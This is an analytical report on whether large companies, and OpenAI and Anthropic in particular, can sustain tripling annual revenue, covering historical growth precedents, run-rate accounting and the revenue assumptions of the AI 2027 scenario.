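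Some companies evidently keep part of their advantage for a long time after the initial drop, which fits the long runs that Chan and colleagues found. If growth faded by the same proportion every year, a correlation of 0.30 between single years would imply one of about 0.08 between one five-year period and the next. The actual five-year correlation was at least 0.17.

Growth also fades to zero in the formula, while most companies at least keep pace with inflation. At r = 0.7, the small company's revenue would level off permanently at about $331 million. So the formula is useful for a few years ahead, but not for decades.

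### Why growth fades

Growth can slow even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company with $10 million of revenue wins a contract worth $16 million a year, while the rest of its business grows 40% to $14 million. Its total revenue triples to $30 million. The next year it keeps the contract and the rest of the business grows 40% again, but total revenue rises only 19%, to $35.6 million, because the contract adds no further growth. This is an example of regression to the mean. An extreme year is usually due in part to luck or to an event that won't recur, so the following year tends to be closer to normal.

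Regression to the mean happens in both directions of time, so researchers can test for it by tracing companies backward as well as forward. Mauboussin and colleagues did this for about 6,600 companies, using returns on investment instead of sales. The companies with the highest returns in 2005 had drifted toward the average by 2015, and those with the highest returns in 2015 had also been closer to the average in 2005. Competition can't explain the backward pattern, so it can't be the whole explanation. The Swedish finding that high-growth firms had been slowing before their fast period also fits regression to the mean. If growth faded only because successful firms ran out of customers, we wouldn't expect them to have been slowing beforehand.

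Rivals do seem to affect profits. In a competitive market, high profits attract other companies, which cut prices or copy the product. Chan and colleagues use this to explain why profit growth didn't persist. Sales growth did persist, so rivals may reduce a company's profit margins well before they stop its sales from growing. But a company that keeps cutting prices to win customers would show the same pattern, so we can't tell from the accounts alone which explanation is right.

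Market saturation is the most predictable limit. If a product has a million potential customers and 10,000 of them already use it, four triplings bring the total to 810,000, and a fifth is impossible. To triple its revenue again, the company would have to charge more or sell something new.

Hiring and capacity can slow a company much earlier. If staff numbers triple along with sales, two thirds of the employees at the end of each year will have joined that year. A factory or data center also takes time to build, and someone has to pay for it before it earns anything. Daunfeldt, Halvarsson and Mihaescu (2016), in *High-Growth Firms*, found that Swedish high-growth firms had low profits and weak finances before they took off. They suggest this is one reason so few can keep growing fast. That explanation is plausible, but their data covered only 2007 to 2010, which included a severe financial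 crisis.

None of these studies can separate saturation from limits on capacity. *The Base Rate Book* shows slower growth at larger companies, but either of these could cause that, as could the steadying effect of having many products and customers. Separating saturation from limits on capacity would take data on prices, order backlogs and unserved customers. Unlike a saturated company, a company short of capacity has buyers waiting, so it can usually raise its prices, and its growth may speed up again when new capacity opens.

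It is also uncertain how much of the present demand for AI will last. Tunguz observes that managers and boards are insisting on adopting AI before the returns are clear, so companies buy quickly and try several suppliers at once. Some of that revenue could disappear when the experiments end. But software that does a worker's job can justify much larger contracts than software that only helps the worker. Tunguz thinks it is too soon to tell whether those contracts will last.

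## Has any large company tripled its revenue year after year?

Several companies with more than $1 billion of revenue have tripled it in a single year, but none of those described below did so again the next year. Most of these triplings had causes that could not recur on the same scale, such as the opening of a gas terminal or a shortage of memory chips. The companies that grew fastest for longest roughly doubled their revenue each year.

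### Two searches for a precedent

The best-known search is *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, which Greg Burnham of Epoch AI published in October 2025. It compares OpenAI with other companies at two stages of growth, from $1 billion to $10 billion in yearly revenue and from $10 billion to $100 billion.

Wildeford reports in *AI is probably not a bubble* that Epoch AI found OpenAI on a path similar to Google's from 2003 to 2006, Uber's from 2015 to 2020, and that of Cheniere, a US exporter of liquefied natural gas, from 2016 to 2020. But OpenAI went from $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue faster than Google or Cheniere did. By Wildeford's dates, its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in August 2023 and $10 billion in June 2025, 22 months later. Google's quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, reached $1 billion in early 2003 and $10 billion in mid-2006, more than three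 years later. Cheniere had its first billion-dollar year in 2016 and its first ten-billion-dollar year in 2021.

Burnham found that the seven US companies mentioned earlier completed the second stage, with Tesla and Meta the fastest at seven years. According to The Decoder, Google took a decade, and Moderna and Cheniere, which had also reached $10 billion quickly, have never passed $40 billion. Speed in the first stage has evidently been a poor predictor of how a company does in the second.

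These are the seven companies that Epoch AI could find, and the record of seven years depends on rounding and on which year the count starts. Tesla's annual revenue peaked at $97.7 billion in 2024, just short of $100 billion. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, first exceeded $10 billion in annual revenue in the twelve months to January 2019 and $100 billion in the twelve months to January 2025, six years later. But even growing tenfold in five years takes only 58% growth a year, so none of these corrections brings the record close to tripling every year.

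The second search came in April 2026, when Anthropic's run rate had just passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* describes a search for any company, in any industry or era, that had grown as quickly at that size through its own sales rather than acquisitions. The search found none in technology, oil or wartime manufacturing. OpenAI came closest, followed by Zoom, which roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic from a far smaller base. Standard Oil took 34 years to dominate its industry, with the help of secret railroad rebates and forced acquisitions. Established software companies grew even more slowly than Google. According to Tunguz, ServiceNow took 20 years to reach $10 billion of revenue and Shopify took 18.

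Axios doesn't explain how it searched, and its comparison with Google is uneven. It calculates that Anthropic added nearly four times as much to its run rate in one quarter as Google added to its revenue in its best three years. Counting dollars added favors the larger company, and a run rate isn't the same as booked revenue. Growth factors are a fairer test, and by that measure Anthropic still grew much faster. Its run rate grew 3.3-fold in about a quarter, while Google's revenue grew 14-fold from 2002 to 2005, or 2.4-fold a year.

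### Seven surges and how they ended

The table shows seven companies' revenue, taken from their annual reports, starting with the last year before a surge. Figures are in billions of dollars, with each year's growth factor in parentheses.

| Company and starting year | Start | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later | 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2002 | 0.44 | 1.47 (3.3) | 3.19 (2.2) | 6.14 (1.9) | 10.6 (1.7) |
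| Meta, 2009 | 0.78 | 1.97 (2.5) | 3.71 (1.9) | 5.09 (1.4) | 7.87 (1.5) |
| Tesla, 2012 | 0.41 | 2.01 (4.9) | 3.20 (1.6) | 4.05 (1.3) | 7.00 (1.7) |
| Gilead, 2013 | 11.2 | 24.9 (2.2) | 32.6 (1.3) | 30.4 (0.9) | 26.1 (0.9) |
| Cheniere, 2016 | 1.28 | 5.60 (4.4) | 7.99 (1.4) | 9.73 (1.2) | 9.36 (1.0) |
| Moderna, 2020 | 0.80 | 18.5 (23) | 19.3 (1.0) | 6.8 (0.4) | 3.2 (0.5) |
| Nvidia, fiscal year to January 2023 | 27.0 | 60.9 (2.3) | 130.5 (2.1) | 215.9 (1.7) | – |

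No company in the table tripled its revenue twice, and only Cheniere did so from a start above $1 billion.

Google grew by selling advertisements next to search results, and later on other companies' websites, to businesses that paid only when someone clicked. These customers kept buying, so each year's revenue became the base for the next. No single event ended this rapid growth. Revenue in the last quarter of 2005 was still up 86% on a year earlier (Google, 2006), and annual growth then fell to 56% in 2007, 31% in 2008 and 9% in the recession year of 2009.

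Meta's surge lasted in the same way. Facebook was adding hundreds of millions of users a year around 2010, and when that slowed, phone ads raised revenue per user. Revenue growth sped up again, to 55% in 2013 and 58% in 2014. Annual revenue didn't fall until 2022, when it dropped only 1% in a weak advertising market, after Apple had restricted the tracking of iPhone users.

Tesla grew in steps because it had to build what it sold. Revenue jumped when it began delivering the Model S in volume, again with the cheaper Model 3, and again when its Shanghai factory opened. By 2023 it was cutting prices to keep sales growing against stronger competition, and in 2024 it delivered fewer cars than the year before. *Tesla’s Slowdown Disqualifies It From ‘Magnificent Seven’ Group* suggested that investors stop ranking Tesla with the big technology companies.

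Cheniere is a purer case of growth limited by capacity. It shipped its first cargo of gas from Louisiana in February 2016, and revenue more than quadrupled in 2017 as new liquefaction units started up. Once they were running, revenue could grow only if Cheniere built more units or gas prices rose. Prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, which lifted revenue to $33.4 billion in 2022, but by 2024 revenue had fallen to less than half of that.

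Gilead's hepatitis C sales fell from $19.1 billion in 2015 to $3.7 billion in 2018. Its drugs cured most patients in about twelve weeks, which left fewer people to treat. The sickest patients got treatment first, rivals introduced their own cures, and prices dropped. The earlier surge in sales is also hard to classify as organic, because Gilead had bought the key drug by acquiring its developer, Pharmasset, for $11 billion before the drug had any sales.

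Moderna's growth factor of 23 is the largest here and the least repeatable. Governments bought its Covid vaccine for whole populations in 2021 and 2022, then needed far fewer doses. The pandemic also brought forward several years of new customers for Zoom, but most of them stayed. Zoom's revenue quadrupled in the fiscal year to January 2021 and has remained above that level, though growth has slowed to a few percent a year.

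### Nvidia and Micron

Nvidia comes closest to sustained tripling among very large public companies, and it still only doubled its annual revenue twice. Companies building data centers for AI supplied 90% of its $57 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Total revenue that quarter was nearly ten times that of the same quarter three years earlier, according to The Information. That is growth of about 2.1-fold a year, starting from a quarter when sales of gaming chips were unusually weak.

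Forecasts that Nvidia's rapid growth was ending came too early. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia’s Revenue Can’t Double Anymore* (2025) argued in September 2025 that the slowdown had already arrived, and read Nvidia's share price as a sign that investors thought its hypergrowth was over. Growth had dropped to 56% in the latest quarter, partly because US export controls had cut off sales to China, but it was back up to 85% by the quarter to April 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Billionaire Hedge Fund Manager* (2026).

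Micron, a maker of memory chips, is on course to triple its revenue organically from a base of more than $30 billion, which no company on Burnham's list did. Its revenue was $37.4 billion in the fiscal year to August 2025. Micron (2026) reported $41.5 billion for the quarter to May 2026, up from $9.3 billion a year before. The company expected about $50 billion for the following quarter, according to Quartz (2026), which would bring revenue for the year to roughly $129 billion, or 3.5 times the year before.

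Most of the increase seems to have come from higher prices. In September 2025, Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) forecast revenue of about $12.5 billion for the coming quarter and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of just over 50%, which implies production costs of about $6.2 billion. The forecast of $50 billion came with a gross margin of about 86%, which implies production costs of $7 billion. Revenue would quadruple while production costs rose by about an eighth. Memory makers have had smaller booms like this before, and a glut usually follows when new factories open. Micron's revenue fell by half in fiscal 2023.

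To triple its revenue again through higher prices, Micron would need customers willing to pay about three times as much for each chip. A company that grows by serving more customers, or by selling them more, faces no such immediate barrier. So it matters whether AI developers' revenue rises because people use more AI or because computing power is scarce and expensive.

Neither Nvidia nor Micron is an independent precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic, because all four are growing on the same AI boom. If AI spending fell, the suppliers' revenue would probably suffer first. Wildeford describes how telecom companies invested about $600 billion from 1997 to 2001, much of it in optical fiber that then lay unused. The fiber came into use over the next two decades, too late to help the original investors. Wildeford thinks AI differs in one important way, because companies are using new data centers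 as soon as they open.

### How far "unprecedented" holds

The strongest rival to the record Burnham found among US companies is ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok. FutureSearch calculates that ByteDance took six years, from 2017 to 2023, to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion of revenue. Facebook took 11 years, Google 14 and Microsoft 28. Press reports of ByteDance's internal figures put its revenue at about $7 billion in 2018, $16 billion in 2019 and $34 billion in 2020. It therefore took about four years to go from its first year above $10 billion to its first above $100 billion, much less time than Tesla or Meta. Even so, a hundredfold rise in six years means that revenue grew by an average factor of 2.15 a year, which is less than tripling. The phone maker Xiaomi, also private at the time, grew from about $2 billion in 2012 to $12 billion in 2014, then hardly grew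 at all in 2015.

Accounting choices can also produce record revenue growth. The energy trader Enron reported revenue of $13.3 billion for 1996 and $100.8 billion for 2000, a faster rise than any on Burnham's list. Enron booked the full value of the energy it traded, where a broker would book only its fee or margin, and it collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Nobody has accused the AI developers of anything similar, but comparisons between gross and net revenue still need care. Acquisitions can also raise revenue growth, though they are easier to spot. The US health insurer Centene's revenue grew from $10.9 billion in 2013 to $111 billion in 2020, as fast as Meta's, but Centene bought two large rivals, Health Net and WellCare, during that period.

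Searches by company also miss products that grow inside a larger firm. Apple's sales of iPhones and related products nearly doubled three years in a row, from $6.7 billion in fiscal 2008 to $13.0 billion, $25.2 billion and then $47.1 billion. They passed $100 billion in 2014, five years after passing $10 billion. Apple as a whole grew much more slowly because it already sold computers and music players. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so the iPhone is arguably a better comparison for them than Apple is.

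US aircraft production grew on a similar scale during World War II. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output tripled only in 1941, and the growth factor fell every year after that. Spending on aircraft grew faster than the number built, because the planes got bigger, and some contractors must have grown faster than the industry. But they had one customer, the government, which also paid for many of the factories and stopped buying in 1945.

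A fixed cutoff of $1 billion excludes most of those contractors. US consumer prices have risen more than twentyfold since 1940, so sales of a little over $40 million then would be worth $1 billion now. Inflation matters less for recent cases. Google's revenue in 2002, the year before it tripled, would be about $800 million in 2026 dollars, still just under the cutoff.

The revenue cutoff has a larger effect on which triplings count. Google, Tesla and Moderna all started theirs from below $1 billion. Micron is the only one of these companies to triple its revenue in a year from a starting point above $10 billion. The claim that no company so large has grown so fast in one year is therefore weaker than it was when Axios made it. The claim that no company has sustained that growth is much stronger, because none of these objections includes an example of a company that tripled its revenue two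 years in a row from a starting point above $1 billion.

### Do whole industries grow faster for longer?

George and Rodriguez (2025) argue in *AI Will Supercharge Modelbusters* that the companies that outgrow every forecast appear mostly during platform shifts, when a new technology such as the internet or the smartphone opens a much larger market. Their examples are all winners, but their argument suggests comparing AI with other young industries, which may be better precedents than other firms if AI is a new industry and not just a product.

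Internet advertising revenue in the United States grew thirtyfold from 1996 to 2000, an average of 2.3-fold a year, but it tripled only in the first of those years, when it was still small. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, put revenue at $267 million in 1996, $907 million in 1997, $1.9 billion in 1998, $4.6 billion in 1999 and $8.1 billion in 2000. Then the dot-com companies that had bought many of the advertisements went bankrupt, and by 2002 revenue was a quarter below its 2000 level.

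Google tripled its revenue in 2003, when its market grew only about 21%. It grew largely by taking business from other companies, which a whole industry cannot do. Similarly, You and Bye note that part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, so they add the two companies' revenues together to remove this effect.

Smartphones and cloud computing grew for longer but more slowly. The research firm Gartner counted 172 million smartphones sold worldwide in 2009, 297 million in 2010 and 472 million in 2011, so even at its fastest the market grew about 1.7-fold in a year. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest, grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $107.6 billion in 2024, averaging 38% a year and never exceeding about 70%. Cloud growth has since picked up, reaching 28% at Amazon and 63% at Google in the first quarter of 2026, while both companies were investing heavily in AI.

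According to You and Bye, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fiftyfold in less than three years, from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. The two companies have grown faster than internet advertising, the fastest-growing of these industries, which took four years to grow thirtyfold and started with an eighth as much revenue.

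## How fast have OpenAI and Anthropic grown?

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026. In October and November, however, OpenAI's run rate stalled and Anthropic's grew more slowly than in the spring.

### Run rates since 2023

In the combined series that You and Bye compiled, revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Growth was faster still in the first seven and a half months of 2026, at a pace that would multiply revenue by 7.5 over a full year.

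The table gives the run rates of both companies in billions of dollars.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1 | – | – |
| Start of 2024 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| August 2025 | 13 | – | – |
| Start of 2026 | 20 | 9 | 30 |
| February 2026 | – | 14 | – |
| End of March 2026 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Late May 2026 | – | 47 | – |
| End of July 2026 | 30 | 65 | 95 |
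| End of September 2026 | 50 | 71 | 121 |
| End of October 2026 | – | 81 | – |
| End of November 2026 | 50 | – | – |

Anthropic's figure for the start of 2024 and OpenAI's figures for the start of 2025 and the end of March 2026 come from subtracting the other company's run rate from the combined figure. The figures for the start of 2026 don't quite add up because of rounding. Anthropic announced the $14 billion in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. The $47 billion appears in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). The last two Anthropic figures are from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, where Ehsan (2026) took the $81 billion from a company filing and calculated the $71 billion.

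The combined total for the end of July is lower than Epoch AI's $105 billion because Epoch AI counted OpenAI at $40 billion. OpenAI later told investors in a document that its end-of-July run rate was about $30 billion, according to 鲍's article *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Even the lower total is more than three times the figure for the start of the year.

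If OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion, or 4.4 times its level at the start of the year. They would miss a tripling in 2026 only if that combined rate fell by almost a third in November and December. Anthropic grew ninefold in ten months and accounts for most of the increase. OpenAI grew 2.5-fold in eleven months and would need to reach $60 billion by the end of December to triple.

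### One growth rate or two?

Epoch AI tested whether OpenAI's revenue had grown at one constant rate since early 2023 or had changed pace. Revenue that grows at a constant rate forms a straight line when its logarithm is plotted against time, so Epoch AI fitted OpenAI's reported run rates with one straight line, and then with two lines that meet where the growth rate changes.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can bend to follow the data. The analysts therefore compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it is

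BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters. The model with the lower score wins. The bent line has two extra parameters, which are the second growth rate and the date of the break. With twelve data points, for example, these would add 2 × ln(12), or about 5, to its score. It would win only if it reduced the squared errors by more than a third.

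The bent line won, with a break at the end of 2023. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 13.8-fold a year before the break, with a 90% interval from 9.5 to 20.0. From then until August 2025 it grew 3.2-fold a year, with an interval from 3.0 to 3.4. To get these intervals, the analysts drew 5,000 random samples from their data points and fitted each one again.

The second interval is narrow because the reported run rates lay close to a straight line. It doesn't allow for changes in what OpenAI counts as revenue, and the test can't show how long the second growth rate will last. But the trend has held up surprisingly well. Extended from $13 billion in August 2025, it gives about $21 billion for the end of 2025 and $50 billion for the end of September 2026. OpenAI's reported run rates on those dates were $20 billion and nearly $50 billion, although it fell well behind the trend in between. At the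 end of November 2026, OpenAI was nearly a fifth below the trend's $61 billion.

### Booked revenue

Anthropic's booked revenue is better documented, because a company must publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, then amended it on November 2 to add the third quarter and on November 10 to add the October run rate. The 2026 quarterly accounts are unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and its figures mostly reach the press through investors and unnamed sources.

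| Quarter | Anthropic, $ billions | Growth on the quarter before | OpenAI, $ billions | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.38 | – | – | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | – | – | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 6.7 | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 10 | nearly 50% |

The Anthropic figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with the first-quarter figure calculated from the half-year total. OpenAI's second-quarter figure comes from *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report on KSL, and its third-quarter figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

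Anthropic booked nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, twelve times its 2024 total, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). It booked more than that in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Early press reports of its quarterly revenue proved accurate. The figures of $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) were all within 2% of those in the filing.

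Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year before. If the retention figure covers all customers, those from a year earlier supplied nearly three quarters of the revenue. Over the same year, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900, so many of the large customers had presumably been small ones a year earlier.

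### Why Anthropic's two growth rates disagree

Whether Anthropic's revenue is growing faster or slower than tripling each year depends on the measure. Its booked revenue grew 46.7% from the second quarter to the third, and four such quarters in a row would multiply it by 4.6. Its run rate rose 25% in three months, from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion on October 31, a pace that would multiply it by 2.4 in a year.

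The two measures cover different months. Growth in booked revenue compares average sales from July to September with average sales from April to June, so it still includes much of the spring surge. By the end of July, Anthropic's run rate was already 41% above its average pace in the second quarter. If sales had stayed at that level for the rest of the third quarter, booked revenue would still have risen about 41%, nearly all of the 47% increase.

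The 2.4-fold rate averages two very different periods. The run rate rose only 9% in August and September combined, a pace of 1.7-fold a year. It then rose 14% in October, which would be almost fivefold if it lasted a year.

In the fourth quarter, the lag will make Anthropic's growth look weaker than it is. To stay on pace to triple in a year, Anthropic would have to book $22.3 billion in revenue. Even if its run rate kept rising 14% a month through December, it would book only about $21.8 billion, because slow growth in August and September lowered the starting point. The lag will make OpenAI's growth look stronger than it is. If its run rate stayed at $50 billion all quarter, OpenAI would still book $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter.

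### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

In mid-August 2026, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion. On September 29, Mills reported that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion. The Nasdaq fell 1.25% that day (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

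The August figure was already too high. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that it included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to Azure cloud customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, under a new agreement with Microsoft.

Unnamed sources have given two explanations for the $70 billion. One is that investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, so they added cloud partners' sales of OpenAI's models. The other is that a single investor made an estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70% during the third quarter. The second fits the arithmetic, since 70% growth from $40 billion gives $68 billion. The first works only if the partners keep most of the revenue from those sales. If they kept about 16%, as Anthropic's partners do, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion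 of sales. Both explanations could be partly true.

OpenAI's booked revenue supports the correction. If the run rate rose steadily from about $28 billion to $50 billion over the third quarter, OpenAI would have booked about $9.5 billion, close to the reported $10 billion. A rise from $40 billion to $68 billion would have produced about $13 billion.

The correction lowered OpenAI's run rate by nearly 30% but hardly changed its growth rate. Mills had reported growth of more than 70% during the quarter, and Wheatley describes an investor presentation that put it at 77%. The mistake therefore mattered much more for comparing the two companies' sizes than for measuring OpenAI's growth.

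### How each company counts

Anthropic has two kinds of customers, those who pay for the amount of AI they use and those who pay a monthly subscription. Its run rate is

run rate = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so the first part avoids the distortion of comparing a 28-day February with a 31-day March. But it multiplies anything unusual in those four weeks by thirteen. Willison repeats an anonymous consultant's story about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. If the story is true and all the spending fell within one 28-day period, that client alone would have added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run rate, or about a seventh of the total in late May.

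Ehsan notes other weaknesses in the run rate that Anthropic discloses. Nobody outside the company has verified it, holidays can affect it, and it can include fees from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its rules.

OpenAI's method is less clear. Landymore (2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*) describes it as adding revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of yearly usage based on recent data. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

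The effect of the two companies' different methods of booking cloud sales is easier to estimate. Cloud partners keep about 16% of what they earn from selling Anthropic's models, and these sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to KSL. If Anthropic had booked only its own share, its revenue would have been about 8% lower. If the proportions are still the same, its October run rate would be about $75 billion instead of $81 billion, still far above OpenAI's $50 billion. The effect on growth is small. If the share of sales through partners rose from 50% to 60% in a year, Anthropic's method would overstate its growth factor by less than 2%.

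Double counting is a bigger problem for estimates of the whole industry. Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant for $100 a month and pays Anthropic $60 of that to use Claude. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $160, but the customer paid only $100. The research newsletter Exponential View removes such overlaps, and You and Bye cite its estimate of about $175 billion a year for the generative AI industry in June 2026. The combined series for OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoids this problem because a start-up's payments to Anthropic appear in it only once.

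Even without double counting, some of the demand may depend on investors' money. If a start-up charges its customers less than it pays for Claude, its investors are covering the difference, and Anthropic would lose that revenue if the investors stopped. Internet advertising had the same weakness before the dot-com crash. The published figures don't show how much of either company's revenue comes from such start-ups.

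Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud spending. That can make their cloud businesses look stronger, but it doesn't add to Anthropic's revenue.

### Why growth slowed

The main reported cause of OpenAI's stall is the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about 20% below the company's expectations, at least partly because of the model. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Landymore adds that customers haven't increased their spending, though this is more a description of the stall than a cause.

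Competition probably contributed. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has been taking market share, but it only came out in the second half of November, so it can't explain October. Amazon's Ergo came out in December, after the stall. According to 鲍, OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't meet the company's safety standards. The delay may have given customers less reason to increase their spending in the early autumn.

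Anthropic's slow months came earlier, in August and September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, blames this slowdown on a run of models that users disliked, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from customers who use its Fable model, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. If so, part of October's 14% jump came from customers returning from summer holidays.

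Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, booked revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%. This calculation assumes customers would have used just as much at the higher prices, so it probably overstates the effect.

A shortage of computing power may have held Anthropic back too. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. That spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid extra if it had idle computers, but AI developers also need computing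 power to train new models, so the spending doesn't prove that customers were waiting.

### The case for a rebound

Both companies have slowed before and then sped up. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic might be slowing, because its revenue had been growing sevenfold a year since July 2025, down from a longer-run tenfold. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in one quarter.

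OpenAI's growth has been even more uneven. Its run rate rose from $20 billion to about $28 billion in the first half of 2026, a pace of about twofold a year, although the loss of the Azure money makes that growth look somewhat slower than it was. The run rate then rose 77% in three months, as demand for its newer models and business products picked up, before staying flat for two months. From the end of June to the end of November, it grew at an average pace of nearly fourfold a year. Because OpenAI's growth has been so uneven, two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting change.

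Mowshowitz predicted on October 28 that Anthropic's growth would pick up in the fourth quarter, and the October run rate, published two weeks later, fits this. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic was set to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic would have to grow about 11% a month to get there from $81 billion, slightly faster than the 9.6% needed to triple in a year.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, eleven times its October run rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The commitments show that its managers expect much more growth, but not that customers will buy enough to produce it. Anthropic also warned in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Companies selling shares routinely include such warnings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what the managers expect.

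Each company may also be growing partly by taking business from the other. OpenAI surged in the third quarter while Anthropic slowed, then stalled in October while Anthropic jumped, as we would expect if businesses switch to whichever company has the better model. The combined run rate is therefore the better guide to growth, and it slowed less abruptly than either company's own. It rose about 13% a month in August and September, then about 8% in October if OpenAI was flat, which is slightly below the pace needed to triple in a year.

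Figures for the end of December will be hard to interpret. Anthropic's 28-day period will include Christmas, when many offices are closed, while OpenAI's advertising business will have had its busiest season. A run rate from late January would better show whether growth has recovered.

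## What revenue growth do AI scenarios assume?

In AI 2027, the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, the leading developer roughly triples its revenue every year through 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have projected slower growth for the years after that. Actual revenue has exceeded most of these figures so far, although OpenAI is about to miss its latest target.

### OpenBrain's revenue

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes month by month how the next few years might go. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever AI developer is ahead. OpenBrain's AI takes over coding in March 2027, and by December it is much better than the best humans at every mental task.

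The revenue figures, in billions of dollars, come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario. It starts from OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024 and assumes that growth would slow only slightly, because customers would pay high prices for AI agents that work like remote employees.

| Year | Revenue | Growth factor | Cost of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | – | 1.8 |
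| 2024 | 4 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 2025 | 14 | 3.5 | 16 |
| 2026 | 45 | 3.2 | 40 |
| 2027 | 140 | 3.1 | 100 |

The scenario itself gives OpenBrain only $35 billion of revenue in 2026. That fits better than $45 billion with the run rates the forecasters had in mind, about $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion a year later. Growth at a constant rate between them would bring in about $33 billion over the year. A company that booked $45 billion while tripling its sales would finish the year at a run rate of about $74 billion, not the $50 billion Dean gives elsewhere in the supplement.

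In the story, this revenue pays for AI research. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027. The portion of the company's computing power that runs products for customers falls from a third in 2024 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027. By then, research experiments use 35%, generating training data uses 22%, training uses 20%, and running hundreds of thousands of copies of the AI systems that do research uses 6%.

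OpenBrain also withholds its best models, Agent-2 in January 2027 and its successor Agent-3 in March, and doesn't release a cheaper version of Agent-3 until July. So for the first half of 2027, revenue has to keep tripling while OpenBrain relies on Agent-1, which the story compares to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. That is a demanding assumption if You and Bye are right that better models drive much of the real developers' growth.

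In Dean's figures, OpenBrain's revenue covers its computing costs from 2026, though not if it earns only $35 billion that year. The real OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Landymore, on about $10 billion of revenue, and investors have had to fund the shortfall.

### How FutureSearch got to $100 billion

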